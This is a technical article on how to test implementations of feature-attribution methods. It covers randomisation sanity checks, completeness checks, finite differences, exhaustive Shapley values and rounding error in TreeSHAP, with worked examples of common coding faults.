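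The experiments used Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The researchers compared maps using SSIM, rank correlation with and without absolute values, and a correlation between the maps' edge directions.

The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map. In one example, a network that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a copy with entirely random weights.

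For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions. With absolute values, the rank correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, made the same point in a reply that year. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) summarises their point as being that the method passes if the tester keeps the signs.

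### What the critics found

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the failures may come from the choice of task. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, and a random network might respond to it for that reason alone. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps could be similar even if the attribution method were faultless.

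To distinguish between these explanations, they built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from an untrained one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some images and trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and used only one of them to determine the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the relevant object.

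Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps that readers have to compare by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. The evidence doesn't show that the method is safe on ordinary photographs, where it can give nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. They accept that attributions should depend on the model, but worry that this requirement may be too weak to separate the many available methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass on their tasks.

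Binder and colleagues object to how the test measures similarity. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero if the maps are unrelated noise. Because the test rewards low similarity, a program that ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers would get an excellent score. The calibration figures in the 2018 paper support this. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random ones, the average SSIM and both rank correlations were within 0.001 of zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also tend to be noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

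Randomising from the top down causes another problem, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers don't use part of the image, changing the layers above cannot make the output depend on it, so a correct attribution for that part stays at zero. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as a second group of equal size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is then at most about 3%.

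Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the model had changed only a little, a faithful attribution map should also have stayed similar.

These effects may explain why Binder and colleagues found that randomisation tests conflict with a test based on blurring. They blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this measure than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly under randomisation. They acknowledge that the blurring test also has weaknesses, because it feeds the model unnatural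 images. Several of them also helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that their argument favours. But the algebra doesn't depend on who developed LRP, and neither does their recommendation to use the randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes two revised versions of the test. One averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. With this averaging, gradient-based methods scored worse, as expected from the noise argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap or the averaging removes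 only a small part of the noise.

Their other version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the values are spread), and reports the relative increase after complete randomisation:

$$\frac{\text{entropy after} - \text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}$$

Hedström and colleagues expect a good method to give a positive result, because a random model should produce a less orderly map. None of the ten methods they tested reached the entropy of purely random attributions, and no method was consistently best across tasks.

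A method can also be modified to pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces a modification that compares the gradients of all the class scores, instead of using only the chosen one, and zeroes features deemed irrelevant. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the 2018 tests. The paper also calls for subtler checks, because randomising a layer or all the labels alters a network so drastically.

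### What the test can find in code

All of this work concerns methods, and it mostly takes the code for granted. To see what a randomisation test can find in code, suppose we replace the weights 3, −4 and 1 in the worked function with −2, 1 and 3:

g(x1, x2, x3) = −2·x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2

For the same input and baseline, the average gradient is (1, 7, 0) and the correct attributions are (2, 14, 0). The next table gives the signed rank correlation between the attributions before and after the change. A real test would need far more than three features, but the arithmetic would be the same.

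| What the code returns | Original weights | New weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attributions | (8, −4, 0) | (2, 14, 0) | −0.5 |
| Sign reversed | (−8, 4, 0) | (−2, −14, 0) | −0.5 |
| Multiplier missing | (4, −2, 0) | (1, 7, 0) | −0.5 |
| 50 steps summed | (400, −200, 0) | (100, 700, 0) | −0.5 |
| First two features swapped | (−4, 8, 0) | (14, 2, 0) | −0.5 |
| Input minus baseline only | (2, 2, 4) | (2, 2, 4) | 1 |

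Reversing the sign reverses both rankings, which leaves the correlation between them unchanged. A positive constant factor doesn't alter either ranking, and swapping two features rearranges both lists in the same way. Code with any of these faults passes the test whenever the correct code would. The entropy version has the same weakness. A reversed sign mirrors the histogram and a constant factor stretches it, but the entropy stays the same if the bins scale with the values.

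The 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues contains an error of this kind in its algebra. For a linear model with weights w, it gives Integrated Gradients as (x − x') times w/2. The gradient is w at every point on the line, so its average is also w, and the factor of one half shouldn't be there. For the linear part of the worked function, 3·x1 − 4·x2, the correct attributions are (6, −8), but the formula gives (3, −4). Their code may not have had the same mistake, and if it did, their rank correlations would have been exactly the same.

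Some faults could even improve the score. The missing multiplier acts as a constant factor only at inputs like this one. In an image, the multiplier puts the same shapes into both maps, so omitting it should make them less alike. A tester who took absolute values might prefer the faulty program to the correct one. Leaving dropout on adds noise, which also lowers the similarity.

The test is useful for finding attributions that don't depend on the weights, as in the table's last row. The code might return the wrong tensor, such as the difference between input and baseline, or save the first result and reuse it. The correlation is then 1 however much the model changes. A correlation of 1 could also mean that the test randomised one copy of the model while the attribution code used another, so the tester should also confirm that the model's output has changed.

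Randomising from the top down can also help locate a fault. The plain gradient depends on every layer between the output and the input, so it should normally change as soon as the tester randomises the top layer. If it changes only when the randomisation reaches the third layer, the code probably leaves out the layers above that one.

Guided backpropagation can fail a randomisation test even when the code is correct, so a high similarity between attributions before and after randomisation isn't evidence of a bug. Comparing the raw numbers before any scaling helps to detect one. A program that never reads the weights would return exactly the same numbers after randomisation, but a correct program would normally return slightly different ones, even if the two pictures looked identical.

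Low similarity between the two maps can also mislead. If the code builds a new network for each call without loading the trained weights, it explains a different random model every time. The maps will then differ, and the code will appear to pass. Running it twice on the unchanged model would expose the fault, because Integrated Gradients with fixed integration points should give the same map both times.

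## What can be learned from checking that attributions add up?

A randomisation test can miss a reversed sign or an omitted division, but either error changes the total of the attributions. For many methods, we know the correct total even when we don't know the correct attributions. For example, the attributions from Integrated Gradients should sum to 4 on the worked function. This completeness check works on a network of any size because it needs only two extra runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline.

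The totals match because of the chain rule. At position α on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times the distance that feature travels. For the worked function, this rate is 2(3 + 2α) + 2(−3 + 2α) = 8α, and its average between 0 and 1 is 4. Shapley values add up because every order of adding features starts at the baseline output and ends at f(x), so the credits within each order sum to the whole change, and so do their averages.

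### Which methods have a required total

| Method | Attributions should sum to |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley, DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(x') |
| SHAP's explainers for tree models and deep networks | f(x) minus the average output over background data |
| LRP | f(x), if the bias terms take no share |
| Plain gradient, GradCAM, Banzhaf values | no fixed total |

The condition for LRP concerns biases, the constants that a network's units add to their weighted inputs. If a unit computes 2a + b + 3, and a and b are both 1, its output is 6. LRP's basic rule attributes 2 to a, 1 to b and the remaining 3 to the constant. Some programs spread the constant's share over the inputs and others leave it out. A tester therefore has to know which rule the program follows before treating a shortfall in the total as a fault.

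Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every subset of the other features equal weight. Correct Banzhaf values need not sum to the change in output, so this test does not apply to them. For example, when the inputs of the product x1·x2·x3 go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the output rises by 1. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, but its Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values sum to only 3/4. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, recommend Banzhaf values for tree models because they are faster to compute and less sensitive to rounding.

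Attributions from a method that doesn't guarantee a particular total can still add up to the correct one by chance. The plain gradient of the worked function at (3, 2, 5) is (5, −1, 0), which sums to the correct total of 4. At (2, 4, 5) it is (7, −2, 0), which sums to 5, but the output falls by 5, so the correct total is −5. A tester who tried only the first input could mistake a program that returns plain gradients for a working version of Integrated Gradients.

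### What the total catches

The next table applies the check to the faulty programs from earlier, using midpoints so that the correct program has no approximation error.

| Fault | Attributions at (3, 2, 5) | Sum (should be 4) | Attributions at (2, 4, 5) | Sum (should be −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, −4, 0) | 4 | (5, −10, 0) | −5 |
| Subtraction reversed | (−8, 4, 0) | −4 | (−5, 10, 0) | 5 |
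| Multiplier missing | (4, −2, 0) | 2 | (5, −2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Input used as multiplier | (12, −4, 0) | 8 | (10, −10, 0) | 0 |
| 50 steps summed | (400, −200, 0) | 200 | (250, −500, 0) | −250 |
| First two features swapped | (−4, 8, 0) | 4 | (−10, 5, 0) | −5 |

The check catches every fault except the swap, which passes on both inputs and would pass on any other. It constrains only the total for each input, so with 1,000 features there are 999 independent ways to move credit between them without changing that total. A reported bug in SHAP's tree code moved credit in this way. It gave two features 17.5 and 32.5, while an exhaustive calculation gave them 25 each, and both pairs sum to 50.

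The check is also weak on inputs where the output is close to its baseline value. At (3, 6, 5), the worked function outputs 3, the same as at the baseline, and the correct attributions are (12, −12, 0). Reversing their signs or multiplying them all by 50 still gives a total of zero, so both faults pass the check. A tester should therefore choose inputs whose outputs differ clearly from the baseline's. The baseline should also not be zero, because multiplying by the input instead of by the input minus the baseline then makes no difference.

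A sign fault can also pass if the check contains the same mistake as the program. If a user swaps the input and the baseline when calling the function, the program returns (−8, 4, 0), which sums to −4. A check that uses the same swapped arguments calculates the change in output as 3 − 7 = −4, so the totals agree. The check also passes if the program computes attributions for the wrong class, or for the training loss instead of the logit, and the check reads its outputs from the same setting. It is safer to compute f(x) and f(x') in separate code that names the intended output.

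### Telling a fault from approximation error

Even correct code often misses the total slightly. Suppose a program divides the line into m equal steps and uses the gradient at the start of each. On the worked function it returns (8 − 2/m, −4 − 2/m, 0), which sums to 4 − 4/m. The sum is 0.4 too low with 10 steps and 0.04 too low with 100.

The tester can rerun the program with more steps to find out whether a gap is approximation error. The table shows the sum of the attributions minus the change in output for several versions of this program.

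| Version | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.4 | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| Subtraction reversed | −7.6 | −7.96 | −7.996 |
| Multiplier missing | −2.2 | −2.02 | −2.002 |
| Input used as multiplier | 3.5 | 3.95 | 3.995 |
| Steps summed, not averaged | 32 | 392 | 3,992 |
| First two features swapped | −0.4 | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| All m + 1 endpoints added, divided by m | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

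For most of the faults, the gap settles at a nonzero value or keeps growing. But for the fault in the last row, the gap goes to zero. A correct program that uses the end of each step has exactly the same gap at every step count, so the totals can't distinguish the two programs, however many times they are rerun.

A linear model separates implementation mistakes from the error caused by using too few steps. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so any correct averaging rule gives the exact answer even with one step. Any gap beyond rounding error is therefore a mistake in the implementation. For 3·x1 − 4·x2, with the same input and baseline, the attributions should sum to −2, but the program with the counting mistake gives −2.2 with 10 steps.

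On real networks, the gap may not shrink smoothly as steps are added. The flat function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a corner at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 2, the midpoint rule gives the exact total of 1 with 4 steps but only 0.8 with 5, because the middle point falls exactly on the corner, where software normally sets the gradient to zero. Networks contain many such corners, so comparing 50 steps with 51 is not very informative. It is better to compare widely spaced step counts, such as 50, 200 and 1,000.

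For sampled Shapley values, however, checking the total can't reveal sampling error. A program that tried only the order "x1, then x2" would return (6, −2, 0), which sums to 4 even though the attributions to x1 and x2 are each off by 2. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to sampled subsets of features, constrains the fit so that the attributions have the required total. To find out whether there were enough samples, a user has to repeat the calculation with new ones and see how much the individual attributions change.

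### How close is close enough?

DeepLIFT uses no steps or samples, so its attributions should sum to the change in output from the baseline, apart from rounding error. The gap of 0.66 in the DNA model was too large to be rounding, so the unregistered multiplication was easy to spot once someone checked the totals. Integrated Gradients needs a looser tolerance because it approximates an integral with a finite number of steps. But a 5% tolerance on the total can hide much larger errors in individual attributions, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

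Whether a fixed tolerance is suitable also depends on the size of the model's outputs. According to a copy of SHAP's test code on Snyk, a code-security site, one test requires the attributions plus the average output to come within 0.000001 of the prediction. That is reasonable for the model in the test, which predicts values between 0 and 1. But near 16,000, single-precision numbers (which hold about seven significant digits) are spaced roughly 0.001 apart. The blog post *SHAP Exception* (2021) describes a tree model with an average output of about 15,981 that failed SHAP's check on a single row. The post doesn't establish the cause, but a tolerance of 0.000001 would be far too strict for that model if any part of the calculation used single precision.

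Dividing the gap by the sum of the attributions' absolute values is more sensible than dividing it by the change in output, because the change can be zero or close to it. At (3, 6, 5), for example, the change is 0, and the correct program with 100 steps has a gap of 0.12. The absolute values sum to 24, so the gap is 0.5% of that sum. When checking many inputs, the tester should look at the largest absolute gap, because gaps of opposite sign can average to almost zero.

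### Rounding error in deep trees

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the features, and its depth is the length of the longest series. TreeSHAP, the algorithm SHAP uses to explain such models, calculates Shapley values without trying every subset of features. Its formula is exact, but in deep trees the attributions may miss the total they should add up to by more than a tiny rounding error.

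Karczmarz and colleagues tested the SHAP package's code and their own implementations on an artificial tree with a known answer. The tree's first question sends the input to one of two branches with the same shape. Every leaf has the value 0 in one branch and 777 in the other. Later questions don't affect the output, so the first feature should receive an attribution of 388.5 and every other feature zero. The errors grew exponentially with depth, and at a depth of about 50 they were large enough to obscure the correct values.

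*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) explains where the errors come from. For each leaf, TreeSHAP builds a list of coefficients that grow like binomial coefficients, then adds and subtracts weighted versions of them to get each Shapley value. The largest binomial coefficient is 252 for 10 items and about 126 trillion for 50. When large numbers nearly cancel, their rounding errors can be larger than the difference that remains. For example, a computer that keeps seven digits stores 10,000,000.3 and 10,000,000.1 as the same number, so their difference comes out as 0 instead of 0.2.

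Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids the subtraction by using another formula for the Shapley value. In the worked function, adding x1 raises the output by 6 if x2 is still at its baseline and by 10 if x2 has already changed. If x2 has changed with probability p, the average effect is 6 + 4p, and averaging that over all p from 0 to 1 gives 8, the Shapley value. Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes this kind of average from eight values of p using Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which is also Captum's default integration rule for Integrated Gradients. The factors it multiplies are positive and bounded, so large terms never have to cancel.

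Wettenstein and colleagues used completeness to compare the two algorithms. They trained models on Fashion-MNIST with XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, at increasing maximum depths and measured how far the sum of the attributions was from the required total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. The new algorithm stayed stable with eight points, and even six gave acceptable accuracy.

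Eight points are mathematically exact only for paths with up to 16 different features, and the deepest benchmark model had paths with 48. The algorithm was therefore approximate on that model, but its attributions still came closer to adding up than the exact algorithm's, because its approximation error was smaller than the rounding error of single-precision output. The researchers were testing their own algorithm, but the explanation based on cancellation is convincing and fits the 2021 result. XGBoost's maintainers have merged the code for CPUs, and its release is planned for the version after 3.2.0. SHAP's TreeExplainer calls XGBoost's code for the most common kind of explanation of these models, so many SHAP users would get the change by updating XGBoost.

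The evidence for shallow trees is weaker. Karczmarz and colleagues also report that different implementations ranked the top ten features differently for a health-survey model with trees of depth 4. They suspect numerical causes, but severe cancellation seems unlikely at that depth because the largest binomial coefficient for 4 items is 6. Rounding might have changed the order of features with nearly equal attributions, or the implementations might differ in some unnoticed way. If both sets of attributions add up to the right total, a completeness check can't show which ranking is correct.

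### When the comparison is wrong

A failed check may also mean that the tester compared the sum with the wrong number. For a two-class XGBoost model, TreeSHAP attributes the log-odds (the logit) by default, while users usually look at probabilities. If the worked function is a logit, the correct attributions sum to 4, but the probability rises by only about 0.047, so a tester who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the code was broken.

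Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, encountered this in a study of models that detect attacks on networks of internet-connected devices. The first check of the XGBoost attributions used probabilities, and Tolay concluded that it was not a valid additivity test. A second check compared log-odds on 50 observations, half of them attacks. The average absolute gap was 0.0000017 and the largest was 0.0000043. Even the average would exceed the one-millionth tolerance in SHAP's test, though nothing suggests that these attributions were wrong. Tolay adds that passing the check doesn't show that the attributions are causally valid or make sense for the domain.

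The documentation for SHAP's TreeExplainer now warns about both log-odds and row order. If someone shuffles the data between computing the attributions and the predictions, correct attributions will fail the check. SHAP runs its own check, `check_additivity`, by default, but for tree models it checks only attributions of the raw output, not of the probability or the loss, even with the option on. Alibi, an explanation library from Seldon, has a similar option that also works only for raw output. SHAP's DeepExplainer, which extends DeepLIFT to deep networks with many background examples, also has the check on by default.

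The code that performs the check can itself be faulty. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), its developers introduced the check in November 2019 and seven weeks later fixed a tolerance that was too tight. In October 2023, they extended the check to PyTorch networks and repaired the new check in the same release. In March 2025, they fixed another problem with tight tolerances and a failure caused by integer overflow. (Adding 1 to the largest unsigned 32-bit integer, 4,294,967,295, gives 0.) A failed check is therefore weaker evidence of wrong attributions than it may seem, especially in older versions of SHAP. A tester can rule out a faulty check by adding up the attributions independently, which takes a few lines of code.

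### Switching the check off, or forcing the sum

When SHAP's additivity check raises an error that might be a false alarm, users can turn the check off by setting `check_additivity=False`. A developer of an open-source dashboard for explaining models did this when the check failed in the project's tests of neural networks. The developer suspected a bug in SHAP, described the change as temporary, and noted that users who turned the check off might get inaccurate values.

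The suspicion may well have been right, but with the check off, those tests would also miss any new fault that changed the totals. Marking the test as an expected failure would have let the project continue while recording the size of the gap, and would have alerted the developers when an update to SHAP fixed the problem.

Rescaling the attributions to the required total is worse, because it hides the error. Using the input as the multiplier gives (12, −4, 0), which rescaling turns into (6, −2, 0). This passes the check, even though the correct attributions are (8, −4, 0). Later results will also pass, whatever is wrong with them, unless they sum to zero before rescaling, as (10, −10, 0) does at the second input.

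Rescaling can even make correct attributions wrong. In the forum thread *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, a user expected the scores to sum to the model's output, an estimated treatment effect, and wondered whether the baseline was wrong. Correct scores don't sum to the model's output if the baseline's output isn't zero, which may explain the mismatch. On the worked function, rescaling the correct scores (8, −4, 0) to sum to the output of 7 would change them to (14, −7, 0).

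The ratio of the total to its required value is more useful as a clue. With the subtraction reversed, the ratio is −1 at both (3, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 5). If the code sums 50 steps without dividing by 50, the ratio is 50 at both. A ratio that stays the same across inputs points to a constant factor somewhere in the code, and the programmer can often find the line from its value. A ratio of −1 suggests a reversed subtraction, one equal to the number of steps suggests a missing division, and 1/32 suggests an average over a batch of 32. Without the multiplier, the ratio is 0.5 at one input and −0.5 at the other, so no constant can correct the results and the programmer should look for a missing or incorrect term.

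## How can attributions be compared with an independent calculation?

The completeness check misses attributions swapped between features because it tests only their total. To catch a swap, a tester needs the correct attribution for each feature, calculated without the code under test. Software testers call such a calculation an oracle. A large network rarely has one, but testers can usually find one for part of the program or for a small model. Many coding mistakes show up on a small model too.

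### Finite differences

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both depend on the gradient, which a tester can estimate from the model's outputs alone. The tester raises one feature by a small step h, lowers it by the same step, and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. For the worked function at (3, 2, 5) with h = 0.1, moving x1 up and then down by h gives outputs of 7.5 and 6.5, so the estimate is 1/0.2 = 5. Doing the same with x2 gives 6.9 and 7.1, so the estimate is −1. Both estimates equal the corresponding entries of the gradient (5, −1, 0) exactly, because the worked function is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

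On a curved function, the formula has an error that depends on the step h. The slope of x³ at x = 1 is 3, but the formula gives 3 + h². A smaller step reduces this truncation error but increases the rounding error, because the computer subtracts two nearly equal outputs and divides by a very small number. The table gives rough error sizes for single-precision numbers.

| Step h | Truncation error | Rounding error |
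|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.004 | 0.000016 | 0.000025 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01 |

With a step h of 0.00000001, a single-precision program stores both 1 + h and 1 − h as 1, so the estimate is zero. The best step for this function is about 0.004 in single precision and about 0.000004 in double precision, which holds about 16 digits. Double precision also cuts the smallest achievable error from about 0.00004 to less than a billionth, so converting the model to double precision before the check is worthwhile.

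ReLU networks cause a further problem because their slopes change abruptly at corners. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 to the left of x = 1 and 0 to the right. At x = 1, the central-difference formula gives 0.5 for any step size, while the framework normally returns 0. Both values are acceptable because the function has no single slope there. At x = 0.9995, the true slope is 1, but a step of 0.001 crosses the corner and gives 0.75, while a step of 0.0001 stays on one side and gives 1. If a discrepancy disappears when the tester shrinks the step, a corner is a more likely cause than an implementation error.

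Checking every feature takes two runs of the model per feature, or 301,056 runs for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A faster check moves all the features at once in a random direction and compares the slope measured by finite differences with the slope calculated from the gradient. In the direction (1, 2, 3), the gradient (5, −1, 0) gives a slope of 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, and finite differences also give 3. If the code had swapped the first two features, the slope calculated from the gradient would be 9.

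The check is also very sensitive to dropout. If dropout acts on the product x1·x2, as in the earlier example, the estimate for x1 with h = 0.1 is −55, 3, 7 or 65, depending on what dropout does in each of the two runs. The average is still 5, but a single result of 65 is too far from 5 to be mistaken for sampling error.

Finite differences test only the gradient, not the attribution rule built on it. A program can compute every gradient correctly and still reverse the sign of the attributions by subtracting the input from the baseline. To test the rule too, the tester can write a separate version of Integrated Gradients that uses finite differences at each point on the line between the baseline and the input, though this is practical only for models with few input features.

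Methods that replace the gradient need a reference other than finite differences. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, the gradient that reaches the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so correct code returns 0 although the slope is 1. LRP doesn't return slopes either. If a unit computes 2a + b + 3, with a = 3 and b = 1, LRP's basic rule attributes 6 to a, whose slope is 2. For these methods, the tester has to apply the rule by hand to a small network. Finite differences can still reveal faults outside the rule, because the code should return the ordinary gradient when the rule is switched off.

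### A linear model

For some models, the correct attributions follow directly from the weights. If f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, the attribution to feature i should be

w_i · (x_i − x'_i)

For a linear model with weights w_i, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and single-baseline Shapley values should all give feature i an attribution of w_i(x_i − x'_i), to within rounding error, where x is the input and x' is the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives this result because the gradient is w_i everywhere on the line between x' and x. DeepLIFT gives it because a linear model has no nonlinear operations whose gradients need replacing. Single-baseline Shapley values give it because changing feature i from x'_i to x_i has the same effect whatever order the features are changed in.

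The function x1 + x2 + x3, with the inputs moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), is a poor test, although many programmers would choose it. Its correct attributions are (1, 1, 1). The table compares it with 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3·x3 + 7, with the inputs moving from (1, 1, −2) to (4, 3, 2).

| Fault | Simple test | Better test | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | (6, −10, 12) | |
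| Multiplier missing | (1, 1, 1) | (2, −5, 3) | Features that move by amounts other than 1 |
| Input used as multiplier | (1, 1, 1) | (8, −15, 6) | A non-zero baseline |
| First two features swapped | (1, 1, 1) | (−10, 6, 12) | Unequal weights |
| Absolute values taken | (1, 1, 1) | (6, 10, 12) | Weights of both signs |

The better test catches all four faults, which the simple test misses, and takes no more computation. The weights and distances should also differ enough that no two features have equal attributions, because the test can't detect a swap between features that do.

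A linear model can't test whether a program follows the line from baseline to input correctly, because code that takes the gradient only at x still gives the right answer. On the worked function, that code returns (10, −2, 0) instead of (8, −4, 0), so a second test with a product is worthwhile. A third test, with a square or a cube, would expose mistakes in the integration weights.

DeepSHAP, the method behind SHAP's DeepExplainer, also gives exact Shapley values on linear models. Sarpong and Commey extend this claim to networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but it fails for ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which returns the smaller of two non-negative features. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the second ReLU outputs zero at both points, so the DeepLIFT rule that DeepSHAP uses attributes the whole change to x1, giving (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), so a test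 that expects a match here would fail even on correct code.

### Trying every subset

A tester can compute exact Shapley values for any model with few features directly from the definition. The program runs the model once for each subset of the features, with the features outside the subset set to their baseline values, and then applies the Shapley formula to the outputs. The function in the worked example needs eight runs. For x1, the table gives the output without x1, the gain from adding it, and the weight from the formula.

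| Other features present | Output without x1 | Gain from adding x1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 1/3 |
| x2 | −3 | 10 | 1/6 |
| x3 | 3 | 6 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | −3 | 10 | 1/3 |

The weighted gains sum to 8, as they should.

The reference code can contain mistakes too. For example, if it gives all four rows a weight of 1/4, it computes a Banzhaf value instead of a Shapley value. Both are 8 here, so the mistake would go unnoticed. Testing the code on the product of three features would reveal it, because the two values differ for that function.

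The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so ten features need 1,024 model runs and twenty need 1,048,576. At a thousandth of a second per run, ten features take about one second, twenty take about 17 minutes, and thirty take about 12 days. If absent features take their values from 100 background rows instead of one baseline, the run counts and times are 100 times larger.

For tree models, the tester can get around the limit by trying the subsets of each tree's features and adding up the trees' results. This works because, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023), a feature that doesn't appear in a tree gets no credit from that tree when absent features take values from background data. For 1,000 trees with six features each, the tester would try 64,000 subsets, however many features the whole model has.

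### A second implementation

Another library is often the easiest reference. If two programs that different people wrote from the formula agree, that is good evidence against a dropped sign or a missing division, because both people are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The 2020 study of defective dog classifiers checked its own code this way.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the programs aren't independent. On XGBoost models, SHAP's TreeExplainer usually calls XGBoost's code, so comparing the two largely compares a program with itself. Independent programs can also make the same mistake. Captum and the software for DNA models both treated a multiplication as linear and agreed on the wrong attributions.

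Two correct programs can disagree because they use different baselines, or because one explains the log-odds and the other the probability. They may also count features differently. Many models represent a category such as "region" as several yes-or-no columns, and users commonly add the columns' attributions to get one for the category. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) shows that this sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the category treated as one feature. Splitting a feature into columns adds players to the Shapley game, which can also change the other features' attributions.

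It helps to start with the linear model, on which the two libraries must agree, and then add complexity until their attributions differ. If the model still has few features at that point, calculating the attributions from every subset of features shows which library departs from the specification.

### SHAP against exact Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's attributions with exact Shapley values. They took six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features and trained a decision tree on each. They converted the trees into logical circuits, for which an efficient algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. To make the two calculations comparable, they drew inputs uniformly at random, labelled them with the circuit and gave SHAP the resulting data. They compared the two sets of values on all 3,200 possible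 inputs across the six datasets.

SHAP's values never matched the exact ones. SHAP ranked the features in the correct order on 113 inputs (3.53%), all from two of the six datasets. On more than 70% of the inputs, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order.

The 3.53% figure makes the results sound closer to random than they were, because even one pair of features in the wrong order counts as a failure. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get about 22 of them wrong. None of the 2,048 inputs with ten features had more than 16 wrong pairs. Boolean models also often give several features equal Shapley values, and a tiny numerical difference is then enough to determine their order.

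The comparison doesn't show that SHAP's code has a fault. The random data only approximates a uniform distribution, so even perfect code would give slightly different values. SHAP also contains several explainers, which don't all treat absent features the same way. A tester could separate these causes by trying every subset of the features, 1,024 for ten features, with the same data rows and treatment of absent features as the explainer. Any difference beyond rounding and sampling error would then suggest a fault in the code.

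### What does TreeSHAP compute?

TreeSHAP has two forms. The interventional form fills in absent features from background data. The path-dependent form needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. TreeSHAP's inventors said this computes the conditional expectation, which is the model's average output over the rows with the same values for the present features.

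*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) disproves this with six rows of data. The values of (x1, x2) are (0, 0) in two rows, (0, 1) in one, (1, 0) in one and (1, 1) in two. The tree splits on x1 first. If we know only that x2 = 0, three rows fit, and two of them have x1 = 0, so the correct weights for the two branches are 2/3 and 1/3. The algorithm uses 1/2 and 1/2 because it counts all six rows at the first split, including those where x2 = 1.

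Suppose the tree returns 6 when both features are 0, and 0 otherwise. Swapping x1 and x2 changes neither this function nor the data, so we would expect the two features to receive equal attributions at the input (0, 0).

| Treatment of absent features | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 2 | 2 |
| Interventional, with all six rows as background | 2 | 2 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about x1 first | 2.5 | 1.5 |
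| Path-dependent, tree asks about x2 first | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Every row sums to 4, the difference between the output of 6 and the average of 2, so they all pass the completeness check. The last two rows come from trees that return identical outputs for every input.

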